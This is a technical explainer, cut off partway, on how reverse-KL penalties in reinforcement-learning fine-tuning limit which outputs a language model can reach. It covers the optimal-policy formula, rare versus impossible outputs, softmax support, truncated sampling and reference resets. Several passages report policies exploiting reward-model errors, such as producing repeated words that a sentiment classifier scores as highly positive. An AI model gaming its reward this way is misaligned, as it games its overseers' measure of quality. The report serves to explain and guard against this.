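# Reverse-KL penalties and the outputs a fine-tuned language model cannot reach

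## Fine-tuning with a penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. They then fine-tune it, adjusting the network so that it follows instructions, solves problems or writes in ways people prefer. Much of fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training algorithm makes the highly rated ones more probable. The standard recipe, in use since about 2019, adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from a frozen earlier copy of itself, called the reference model. The usual measure of drift is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reverse KL.

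This penalty is infinite for any output the reference model gives zero probability. For outputs it gives a very small probability, the penalty can exceed the highest possible reward. Training may therefore not lead to a better answer, even if the scoring procedure would rate that answer highly. How much is lost this way depends on how rare good answers are under real reference models, how heavily developers weight the penalty, and whether training would have found those answers without it.

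### The probability of a whole output

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To generate text, a program draws a token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole output y, given a prompt x, is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

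The symbol π denotes the policy, the usual reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. For each prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over outputs.

The probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the output gets longer. A 24-token output whose every token has probability 0.5 has a probability of about 1 in 17 million. A thousand-token solution whose every token has probability 0.9 has a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁵. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that token probabilities are usually above zero, but sequence probabilities can be extremely small.

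The probability of one particular output is a poor guide to whether a model can solve a problem, because a correct solution can be worded in a huge number of ways. It is more useful to consider a behaviour, which is a set of outputs that count as doing the same thing, such as all correct solutions to a problem. The total probability that the reference model gives to a behaviour on a prompt is its reference probability, written c. If there are enough correct solutions, c can be 0.3 even when each one has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁵.

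The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with probability above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that the softmax, which turns a network's raw scores into token probabilities, gives every token a positive probability whenever the scores are finite. A language model's support therefore includes every finite output that the generation rules permit. But many correct outputs are so improbable that no realistic amount of sampling would produce them.

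Coverage, the probability a model gives to good outputs, is the more practical notion. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure it by the expected number of samples needed to see an optimal output. For each prompt, this is one divided by the probability of the optimal set, and they average it over prompts. A small value means good coverage. A few hard prompts can dominate the average. If a model succeeds half the time on nine prompts in ten and once in a million tries on the tenth, the average is about 100,000.

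A related quantity, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. If a single sample succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a model with p = 0.01 has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of 63%. Best-of-N sampling, which involves no training, draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Its success also depends on coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that good coverage is sufficient for this method to work and, for at least some reward functions, necessary.

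### Rollouts, rewards and the objective

The policy normally starts as an exact copy of the reference model. In the training loop that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, the policy generates outputs for a batch of prompts, and each output receives a score. A scored output is called a rollout. The score may come from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgments of which output is better, or, for mathematics or code, from a program that checks the answer. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make rollouts with good scores more probable and those with bad scores less probable, and the updated policy generates the next batch. The policy therefore learns only from outputs it generated.

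With the penalty included, the algorithm tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is an output sampled from the policy, and r(x, y) is its reward. E denotes the average over prompts and sampled outputs, so the first term is the expected reward. KL(π‖π_ref) measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference model π_ref, also averaged over prompts. The penalty weight β is the amount of reward needed to offset one unit of divergence.

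Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted a penalty of β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) from the reward for each rollout. If the policy makes an output ten times as probable as the reference does, the logarithm is 2.3, so the penalty is 0.23 with β = 0.1, their setting for news summaries. For an output that is a thousand times as probable, the penalty is 0.69. The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, which they normalised to have a standard deviation of 1 on outputs of the original model.

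KL is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A probability of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target divergence, 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment, and used a controller to raise or lower β to hold that target instead of fixing β.

### Reverse and forward KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, so its direction matters here. Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), is the average of log(π/π_ref) over outputs sampled from the policy π. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), is the average of log(π_ref/π) over outputs sampled from the reference model π_ref.

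Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.99 and B a probability of 0.01, and training has moved the policy to 0.5 for each.

Reverse KL: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614 nats

Forward KL: 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637 nats

Now keep the policy where it is and make B rarer under the reference:

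| Reference probability of B | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.91 | 0.69 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.69 |

If the policy outputs B half the time, reverse KL grows without limit as the reference model's probability of B approaches zero, because each B contributes the logarithm of the policy's probability of B divided by the reference's. Forward KL barely changes, because it averages over the reference's outputs, which rarely include B.

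If the policy drops B entirely while the reference still gives it a probability of 1 in 100, reverse KL is only about 0.01 nats, while forward KL is infinite. A reverse-KL penalty therefore strongly discourages the policy from adopting new outputs but does little to discourage it from dropping outputs the reference produced occasionally.

Reverse KL is the usual choice for the penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared it with forward KL when training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on mathematics, and got better results with reverse KL. This may be because forward KL kept the outputs more varied than was useful for the task. Summing over all possible outputs is infeasible for either direction, so training code estimates the divergence from samples.

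### Why developers add the penalty

The plainest reason for the KL penalty is that the model can produce incoherent text without it. Ziegler and colleagues tested this using a classifier's estimate of how positive a passage sounded as the reward. When they removed the penalty, the policy answered different story openings with the same string of exclamation marks and repeated words like "instantly" and "easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output also produced gibberish. In their experiments with human judges, the penalty was part of the task definition, because the judges rated style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

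The gibberish also comes from the policy exploiting errors in the reward. A reward model is accurate, if at all, only on outputs like those it was trained on. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues say the KL term serves to keep the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model was trained on, and to deter it from collapsing onto a single kind of answer.

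It is less clear how well the penalty guards against exploitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained policies against a proxy reward model and judged them by a separate "gold" reward model, which stood in for the true goal. A larger penalty did not improve the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. Its effect resembled stopping training early, though the result may have been sensitive to the training settings.

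Fine-tuning can also cause forgetting, the loss of abilities that the model had before. Lambert, in *Regularization*, reports a study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which forgetting tracked the divergence between the starting model and the trained one, with an R² of 0.96. This is a good reason to stay near the reference but a weaker reason to use the reverse-KL penalty, because the study measured forward KL. Also, reinforcement learning forgot less than supervised fine-tuning with or without an explicit penalty, because it trained on the model's own samples.

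*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) describes the penalty as designed to keep the policy within the reference model's support. On this view, the restriction is intentional, for the reasons given above. That does not mean it also prevents harmful outputs.

Most systems trained on human preferences still used a KL penalty in 2026, according to Lambert. Many recipes for reasoning models leave it out, and Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained without one. There is less reason to use the penalty when a program checks the answers, because such a program is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

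### Three meanings of "unreachable"

People who say that fine-tuning cannot reach some behaviour may mean one of three things. Two of them concern the best policy, which is the distribution that maximises the objective, whether or not any algorithm finds it.

When c is exactly zero and β is above zero, the best policy gives the behaviour probability zero, because any positive probability makes the penalty infinite. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) works out the case in which only successful outputs earn a reward and the reference never succeeds. Every policy with a finite penalty then earns no reward either, so the best policy is the reference model itself.

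A behaviour can also be effectively out of reach because the penalty is too large. This happens when c, its probability under the reference model, is above zero but so small that the best policy still gives it only a negligible probability. Making the behaviour certain requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/c) nats, and the penalty is β times the divergence. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β is 0.1. If c is 1 in 10,000, the minimum divergence is 9.2 nats and the penalty is 0.92, slightly less than the reward for success. If c is 1 in a billion, the minimum divergence is 20.7 nats and the penalty is 2.07, about twice the reward. The best policy does make such a behaviour more likely, by an amount that can be calculated exactly, but the behaviour remains very rare.

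Finally, training may never sample the behaviour, in which case the algorithm gets no evidence that it is good. Huang and colleagues note that when rewards are 0 or 1, the estimated gradient of the expected reward is zero unless the batch contains a correct output. If c is one in a million, a thousand rollouts on a prompt have about a 0.1% chance of including a success. This obstacle remains even when β is zero, unless training on other prompts happens to make the behaviour more common. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that models without coverage of a target behaviour failed to learn it from a sparse reward, given only when the whole behaviour appears.

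A behaviour can be out of reach in one of these ways and within reach in another. Suppose the reward for success is still 1, the starting model produces the behaviour with probability c = 1 in 10,000, and the penalty is light, with β = 0.01. Always producing the behaviour then incurs a penalty of only 0.09, so the best policy produces it almost every time. Yet a thousand rollouts from the starting model have less than a 10% chance of containing it even once. With c = 1 in 100 and a heavy penalty of β = 1, a thousand rollouts contain about ten successes, but always producing the behaviour would incur a penalty of 4.6, so the best policy produces it less than 3% of the time. A smaller β would help in the second case but not the first, which needs more rollouts or a starting model that produces the behaviour more often.

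## What the mathematics proves about impossible and rare outputs

The policy that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty has an exact formula, so one can calculate the probability it gives each output without training a model. The calculation treats one prompt at a time and assumes that the policy can adopt any probability distribution over outputs, which a real network can only approximate. With the prompt fixed, π(y | x), π_ref(y | x) and r(x, y) shorten to π(y), π_ref(y) and r(y).

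### Why one impossible output makes the penalty infinite

Reverse KL is a sum over outputs:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Suppose the reference gives an output y₀ zero probability, while the policy gives it a probability ε above zero. The term for y₀ is then ε ln(ε/0). Replacing the zero with a small positive number δ gives ε ln(ε/δ), which grows without limit as δ shrinks to zero, so the term is infinite at δ = 0.

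The other terms cannot cancel the infinite one. Some are negative, because the policy makes some outputs rarer than the reference does, but their sum is at least (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε), which is never below −0.37. The whole sum is therefore infinite for every ε above zero, however small.

A policy that copies the reference has a divergence of zero and earns the reference's average reward. A policy that gives any probability to y₀, which the reference never produces, earns a finite reward minus β times infinity. Copying the reference is therefore better for any β above zero, however large the reward for y₀. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that with a forward-KL penalty, the best policy can give probability to outputs outside the reference's support if they earn the highest reward.

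### The same restriction in control theory

The restriction predates its use in language models. In 2006, Emanuel Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* built it into a class of problems in control theory, the study of how to steer a system at the lowest cost. The system in these problems moves at random among a finite number of states. Without control, it moves from state i to state j with probability p_ij. A controller can multiply each of these probabilities by a factor exp(u_j), provided the results still add up to 1, so a probability of zero stays zero. The cost of control is the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones.

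In Todorov's account, the system follows its own probabilities unless the controller accepts a penalty for changing them. The penalty for a move to state j is u_j, the logarithm of the ratio of the move's new probability to its original one. Making a move certain incurs a penalty of 4.6 nats if its original probability is 1 in 100, and 13.8 nats if it is one in a million. This penalty grows without limit as the original probability approaches zero.

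Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, required a move's new probability to be zero wherever its old one is, because otherwise the KL divergence is not well-defined. He used this rule instead of an infinite penalty, but both exclude the same moves. He considered the exclusion a benefit, since it stops a controller from jumping straight to its goal or making physically impossible moves. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, explained that under this condition anything the controller can accomplish could also happen by chance, however small the probability.

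*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, a later paper in the same tradition, multiplies the divergence by a weight λ, which plays the same role as β, and still requires zero probability wherever the default behaviour has zero. Lowering λ does not remove this requirement, but changing the divergence can. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) extended the method to a wider family of divergences, some of which require only that the two distributions overlap.

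In a physical system the rule does no harm, because the moves with zero probability are physically impossible. A language model's outputs are strings of text, none of which is physically impossible. The reference model could assign zero probability to an excellent proof, and the penalty would then exclude it just as it would exclude nonsense.

### The optimal policy

The supplement to Todorov's 2009 paper finds the best controller by rewriting the objective as a single KL divergence. The same steps work with a reward in place of a cost and with the weight β.

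Start from the objective for one prompt:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The reward r(y) is the same number as β ln exp(r(y)/β), so it can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the quantity π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), except that the latter does not add up to 1 over all outputs. Call its total Z and divide by it:

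π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Now π* is a proper probability distribution, and the objective becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The term β ln Z does not depend on the policy, and KL(π‖π*) is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the unique best policy.

The best policy's probability for each output is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a reward of 10 with β = 1 gives the same policy as a reward of 1 with β = 0.1. Adding a constant to every reward on a prompt doesn't change the policy, because the rescaling cancels it.

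The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the strength of the evidence. A reward therefore cannot raise a reference probability of zero, just as evidence cannot raise a prior of zero. Todorov's *General duality between optimal control and estimation* shows that control problems of this kind correspond exactly to problems of inferring a hidden state from measurements.

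Because exp(r/β) is positive and finite for every finite reward, π* has the same support as the reference. Outputs with low rewards become rarer but never vanish. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* gives a separate argument. If a policy gave one of these outputs zero probability, raising that probability to a tiny ε would reduce the penalty by roughly β ε ln(1/ε). The loss in reward is at most proportional to ε, so for small enough ε the reduction in the penalty is larger than the loss in reward.

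The formula also shows that the reference is optimal when it never succeeds and only success earns a reward, because every output in its support then has a multiplier of exp(0) = 1. The reference is also optimal when c = 1, since there is nothing to improve.

### How far the optimum raises a rare success

With rewards of 1 and 0, the formula reduces to a rule about odds. Successful outputs have total probability c under the reference, and each has the multiplier exp(1/β). Failures have total probability 1 − c and a multiplier of 1. If p* is the probability of success under the best policy, then

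p*/(1 − p*) = exp(1/β) × c/(1 − c)

The best policy multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). In Todorov's coin-toss example, the coin is fair, heads has a cost of 1, tails has a cost of 0, and the KL divergence has a weight of 1. The best policy multiplies the odds of tails by e, or 2.72, which lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.27. The total cost is 0.38, compared with 0.5 for leaving the coin alone and 0.69 for making it always land tails.

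The interesting cases for language models have rarer successes and smaller values of β. The table shows the probability of success under the best policy.

| Reference probability c | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻² | 0.027 | 0.996 | above 0.9999 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00027 | 0.69 | above 0.9999 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | above 0.9999 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | above 0.9999 |
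| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁶ | 0.9996 |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵⁰ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 22,000. A success that the reference model produces once in 10,000 attempts becomes the usual outcome, while one that it produces once in 10 billion attempts remains very rare. At β = 0.01 the multiplier is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, and only extremely rare successes stay rare. The bottom row is the same in every column.

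Success and failure become equally likely when c is close to exp(−1/β). For β = 0.1, this threshold is about 1 in 22,000. Halving β squares the threshold, so for β = 0.05 it is about 1 in 485 million. A modest change in the penalty weight can therefore move a behaviour from practically excluded to nearly certain, so a claim that the penalty puts a behaviour out of reach means little without the value of β and the scale of the reward.

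The entry is 0.69 rather than 1 because raising the success rate further would add more to the penalty than to the expected reward. A policy that succeeds 69% of the time has a divergence of 5.7 nats, so its penalty is 0.57 and its net score is 0.12. A policy that always succeeds has a penalty of 0.92 and a reward of 1, so its net score is only 0.08.

A different reward can help the rare cases. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* works out the best policy when the reward is pass@k instead of the success of a single attempt. The result is the same formula with β replaced by

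β / (k(1 − p*)^(k−1))

While success is rare under the best policy, this is close to β/k, so the penalty is effectively divided by k. On prompts the policy already solves reliably, the penalty becomes heavier. For example, when c = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.1, the ordinary objective gives a success probability of 0.02. With k = 8, the formula gives about 0.23, so eight attempts include at least one success 88% of the time. When c = 0, the best policy is still the reference.

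### When a better output loses to a commoner one

So far every failure has earned nothing. Often the rival to a rare, excellent output is a common one that is nearly as good. GX-Chen and colleagues compare two outputs by dividing one optimal probability by the other, which cancels Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = (π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Suppose output *a* has a reward of 1.0 and output *b* has a reward of 0.9, but the reference model produces *b* 10,000 times as often as *a*. At β = 0.1, the difference in reward multiplies the odds of *a* against *b* by e, so the best policy still produces *b* about 3,700 times as often as *a*. This is true even with perfect optimisation and a perfectly accurate reward.

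The two outputs are equally likely when β equals the difference in reward divided by the logarithm of the reference ratio. Here that is 0.1/9.21, or about 0.011. Below this threshold the better output is more likely, and at β = 0.01 it is 2.2 times as likely as the other. The table gives the threshold for other cases.

| How much commoner the worse output is | Reward difference 0.01 | Reward difference 0.1 | Reward difference 1 |
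| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 times | 0.0022 | 0.022 | 0.22 |
| 10⁴ times | 0.0011 | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| 10¹⁰ times | 0.00043 | 0.0043 | 0.043 |
| 10⁴⁰ times | 0.00011 | 0.0011 | 0.011 |

The break-even β is proportional to the better output's reward advantage and inversely proportional to the logarithm of its rarity. Making that output a million times rarer, from 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times less likely than the common answer, lowers the break-even β by a factor of 2.5. Cutting its advantage from 1 to 0.1 lowers it by a factor of 10, so small improvements on a common answer are easier to lose than large ones.

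GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a small simulation. One group of outputs had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, and another had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The predicted break-even β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The trained policy put more probability on the more common group at β = 0.15 and on the higher-reward group at β = 0.10.

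A very small β is also risky because it magnifies every difference in reward, including mistaken ones. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the optimal policy makes the higher-scoring one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If the 0.1 is an error by the reward model, the policy favors the higher-scoring output just as strongly. A β low enough to make a rare but better output likely is therefore safe only if the errors in the rewards are much smaller than the differences that matter.

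If two outputs have the same reward, the exponential in the ratio is 1, so they keep their reference ratio at every β. This is common in mathematics and programming, where a checker gives every correct answer a reward of 1. Suppose a problem has two correct methods, and the reference uses one with probability 0.15 and the other with probability 0.01. At β = 0.1 the best policy is almost always correct, and it uses the common method about 94% of the time and the rare one about 6%. Both methods have become more probable, but their ratio is still 15 to 1, and lowering β further would not change it.

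This limits how common a rare method can become, which the table of successes does not show. If a rare correct method is a million times less common under the reference than another correct method, its share under the best policy is below one in a million at every β. The rise from 10⁻⁴⁰ to above 0.99 at β = 0.01 happens only when everything the reference commonly produces earns less. If the model can already prove a theorem clumsily, a reward that checks only correctness barely raises the probability of a new, elegant proof.

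GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward to remove the ceiling. Their method chooses a common output whose reward exceeds a threshold. It then gives every other output above the threshold the chosen output's reward plus a bonus, equal to β times the logarithm of how many times rarer that other output is under the reference model. The best policy for this new reward makes all outputs above the threshold equally likely. With β = 0.1, an output 10,000 times rarer than the chosen one gets a bonus of 0.92. The bonus grows without limit as an output's reference probability approaches zero, so the method can make rare outputs as likely as the chosen one but can't do the same for impossible outputs.

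### Occasional use costs little

The price of ln(1/c) nats applies to a policy that produces a behaviour every time. If the policy produces it with probability p and otherwise copies the reference, the divergence is

p ln(p/c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − c))

For a behaviour with c = 10⁻¹⁰, a reward of 1 for success and β = 0.1, the costs and gains are as follows.

| Share of outputs p | Divergence (nats) | Penalty | Average reward |
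| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23.0 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.017 | 0.01 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0013 | 0.00013 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

Raising an output's probability from one in 10 billion under the reference to 1% under the policy adds only about 0.17 nats of divergence. Doubling the probability of a common behaviour from 0.3 to 0.6 adds more, about 0.19 nats. An average divergence close to zero therefore does not prove that a policy has stayed with familiar outputs.

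When β is fixed, using an output less often reduces the reward as well as the penalty. In the table, the penalty still exceeds the reward in every row except the last. The penalty per use falls slowly as use becomes rarer, and the penalty and reward balance near the optimum of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ given by the odds formula.

The result is different when developers set a target for the divergence and let β vary to meet it, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments. A target of 6 nats, one of the values they used, would allow a policy to produce this behaviour about 29% of the time. Because the target is an average over prompts as well as outputs, the policy could instead produce the behaviour every time on a quarter of the prompts and match the reference on the rest. Whether it would do so depends on how much reward it could gain from other changes within the same 6 nats.

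If the reference probability of a behaviour is exactly zero, even one use in a trillion makes the divergence infinite. But the divergence grows very slowly as a nonzero reference probability c shrinks toward zero. If a policy produces a behaviour once in a million outputs, a c of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ adds only 0.002 nats. To add a single nat, c would have to be about 10⁻⁴³⁴³⁰⁰. Conclusions about zero reference probabilities therefore do not carry over to tiny nonzero ones, or vice versa.

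### Strings and behaviours

The probability that determines the penalty is that of the whole behaviour, added up over every wording. Splitting the divergence into parts makes this clear. If a policy produces a behaviour with probability p, and the reference produces it with probability c, then

KL(π‖π_ref) = p ln(p/c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − c)) + p × D₁ + (1 − p) × D₂

Here D₁ measures how far the policy has changed the proportions of different wordings within the behaviour, and D₂ does the same for everything else. Neither can be negative, and both are zero if the policy keeps the reference's proportions. Making a behaviour more common therefore incurs the smallest KL penalty when the probabilities of all its wordings rise by the same factor. The best policy raises them this way when all the wordings earn the same reward.

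In the earlier case, c = 0.3 and each particular solution has probability 10⁻⁴⁵. Making the model always solve the problem requires a KL divergence of ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, while making it always give the exact text of one particular solution requires 104 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalties are 0.12 and 10.4. Anyone who used the probability of a single sample solution as c would wrongly conclude that the penalty rules out solving the problem.

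Wu and colleagues likewise define the probability of success on a question as the total probability of all correct completions, and they call the question accessible if that total exceeds a chosen threshold. Training can therefore make a question accessible without adding any strings to the support. Similarly, c is zero only if every string that carries out the behaviour has probability zero. If even one such string has nonzero probability, the penalty is finite, though it may still be very large.

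Which outputs count as one behaviour depends on the question. "Solves the problem" might have a c of 0.3, while "solves the problem by induction" has a c of 10⁻⁶. The penalty for the second is larger, and a reward based only on the final answer does not offset the difference.

A behaviour can be rare because it needs one very unlikely step or because it needs many mildly unlikely ones, and the second kind can be harder to reach. The probability of an output is a product over its tokens, so the negative logarithms of those probabilities add up. A solution that needs one step with a probability of one in a million, and is routine after that, has a negative log-probability of 13.8 nats. A solution that needs 20 steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, has one of 46 nats. If β = 0.1 and no other output earns any reward, the best policy produces the first solution 2% of the time and the second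 about twice in 10¹⁶ attempts. With β = 0.01, it produces either one almost every time.

### Resetting the reference

Developers sometimes replace the reference model with the current policy partway through training. The divergence then starts again from zero, so the penalty no longer counts the changes the policy has already made. Wu and colleagues studied models trained with ProRL, a recipe for long reinforcement learning runs that resets the reference model in this way periodically.

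Suppose each round of training reaches the exact optimum before the reset. The first round gives a policy proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). With that policy as the new reference, the second round multiplies by exp(r(y)/β) again. After n rounds the policy is

π_n(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(n r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The policy after n rounds is the same one that a single round would give with a penalty weight of β/n. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the n rounds multiply the odds of success by exp(n/β).

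With c = 10⁻¹⁰ and β = 0.1 again, one round raises the probability of success to about 2 in a million, two rounds to 0.05 and three rounds to 0.999. The output with a reward of 1.0, which started 10,000 times rarer than the output with a reward of 0.9, gains a factor of e relative to it in each round. It is still slightly less likely after nine rounds and becomes the more likely of the two in the tenth.

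Equally rewarded outputs keep their original probability ratio through any number of rounds, because each round multiplies their probabilities by the same amount. Errors in the reward, however, accumulate. At β = 0.1, an error that raises one output's reward by 0.1 multiplies its probability relative to other outputs by an extra factor of e in one round, and by about 22,000 after ten. The resets have the same drawback as a lower β, since they let the policy move further from the original model in whatever direction increases the reward.

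Real training rounds stop short of the exact optimum, so the odds may grow by less than exp(1/β) each time. If a policy has never sampled a rare success, it may not have increased that success's probability at all, in which case resetting the reference does not help. If an output has a reference probability of zero, the first round leaves it at zero. The policy from that round becomes the next reference, so the KL penalty for giving the output any probability is infinite in every later round too.

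## Whether real models and training code meet the proof's conditions

A reverse-KL penalty excludes an output completely only if the reference model gives it a probability of exactly zero, and a softmax with finite scores never does. The calculations for rare outputs also assume that training follows the penalty's gradient, but some widely used code follows a different gradient.

### Why the softmax leaves no exact zeros

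If the network gives each token i a score zᵢ, the softmax formula is

π(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token, and therefore every permitted output, has a positive probability.

Suppose a vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and no token's score is more than 50 below the highest. Every token then has a probability of at least exp(−50)/150,000, or about 10⁻²⁷, and a thousand-token output has a negative log-probability of at most about 62,000 nats. With β = 0.1, the penalty for always producing that output would be at most about 6,200, which is prohibitive but finite.

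### Where exact zeros come from

Exact zeros come from the software around the network. They can restrict which outputs the policy samples, enter the penalty, or do both.

Truncated sampling is the most common source of zero probabilities. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. The sampler sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the probabilities of the kept tokens to sum to one. These zeros usually stay out of the penalty, because the training program runs the policy and the reference on the finished text and takes both log-probabilities from the full softmax. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) reports that vLLM, a text-generation program, also returns log-probabilities from before truncation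 by default.

Truncation can still keep training from finding a good output. Suppose a solution needs a token that the policy ranks 25th at some step, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. With k = 20, no rollout contains that token there, so the policy gets no reward for it at any β. Choosing it every time would require a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats. The kept set depends on the current policy, so the token can enter later if other training makes it more probable.

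Truncation can also move probability onto tokens that no rollout contains. Training compares each reward with a baseline, usually the average reward for the same prompt. Long wrong answers contribute more tokens than short correct ones, so the average difference from the baseline can be negative over tokens even when it is zero over answers. Wang and colleagues show that this imbalance shifts probability from the tokens truncation keeps to those it excludes. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on mathematics without a KL penalty and counted over-length answers as failures. Its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8% to zero after 50 steps.

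*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a remedy called Keep Sampling Mask. The code records which tokens the sampler kept at each step and applies the same mask to the policy during training. The developers wanted truncation because it prevents extremely improbable tokens from becoming training targets, and they added the mask so that the sampling and trained policies would cover the same tokens. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), the mask sets the score of each excluded token to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero, but the paper's experiments used the simpler solution of turning truncation off. When Wang and colleagues restricted the trained policy to the kept tokens, their model reached 69.2% after 100 steps.

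The mask sets some of the policy's token probabilities to exactly zero without making the penalty infinite. Every token in a rollout belongs to the kept set, and the reference's softmax gives it a positive probability whether or not the code also applies the mask to the reference. The penalty could become infinite if the code truncated the reference to its own most probable tokens, because the policy might then sample a token whose reference probability is zero.

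Constrained decoding forces an output into a format, such as valid JSON, by setting the score of every token that would break the format to minus infinity. If this masking applies only to sampling, the penalty stays finite. If it applies to both the policy and the reference, neither can produce a malformed output, and such outputs contribute nothing to the KL sum. The penalty would become infinite only if the masking applied to the reference but not the policy.

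The vocabulary can also rule out an output. Many tokenizers can encode any text as single bytes, which gives a rare symbol a low probability rather than zero. Without such a fallback, neither the policy nor the reference can produce a symbol missing from the vocabulary, whatever the value of β. Nor can they produce an output longer than the generation limit. If developers add a token to the policy but not to the reference, the token's reference probability is zero and the penalty is infinite.

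Finally, a computer can round a small probability down to zero. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. In the earlier example of a thousand tokens, each with probability 0.9, the probabilities multiply to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶, which rounds to zero. Training code normally avoids this by adding log-probabilities instead. Their sum is about −105.4, which the same format can store.

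Rounding also makes the generating program and the training program compute slightly different token probabilities from the same model. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two programs on one sentence from Qwen3-8B. Most token probabilities were nearly identical, but at one position the most probable token differed. Such differences make the measured log-ratios less accurate, but they do not put an output outside the reference's support.

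For an ordinary softmax reference, the relevant result is therefore the one for rare outputs, where the best policy multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). How the code computes the penalty determines whether training optimizes for that policy.

### How the penalty pushes a rollout down

Code estimates reverse KL from rollouts, usually with one of three estimators from a blog post by the researcher John Schulman:

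K1 = log(π/π_ref)

K2 = ½ (log(π/π_ref))²

K3 = π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref)

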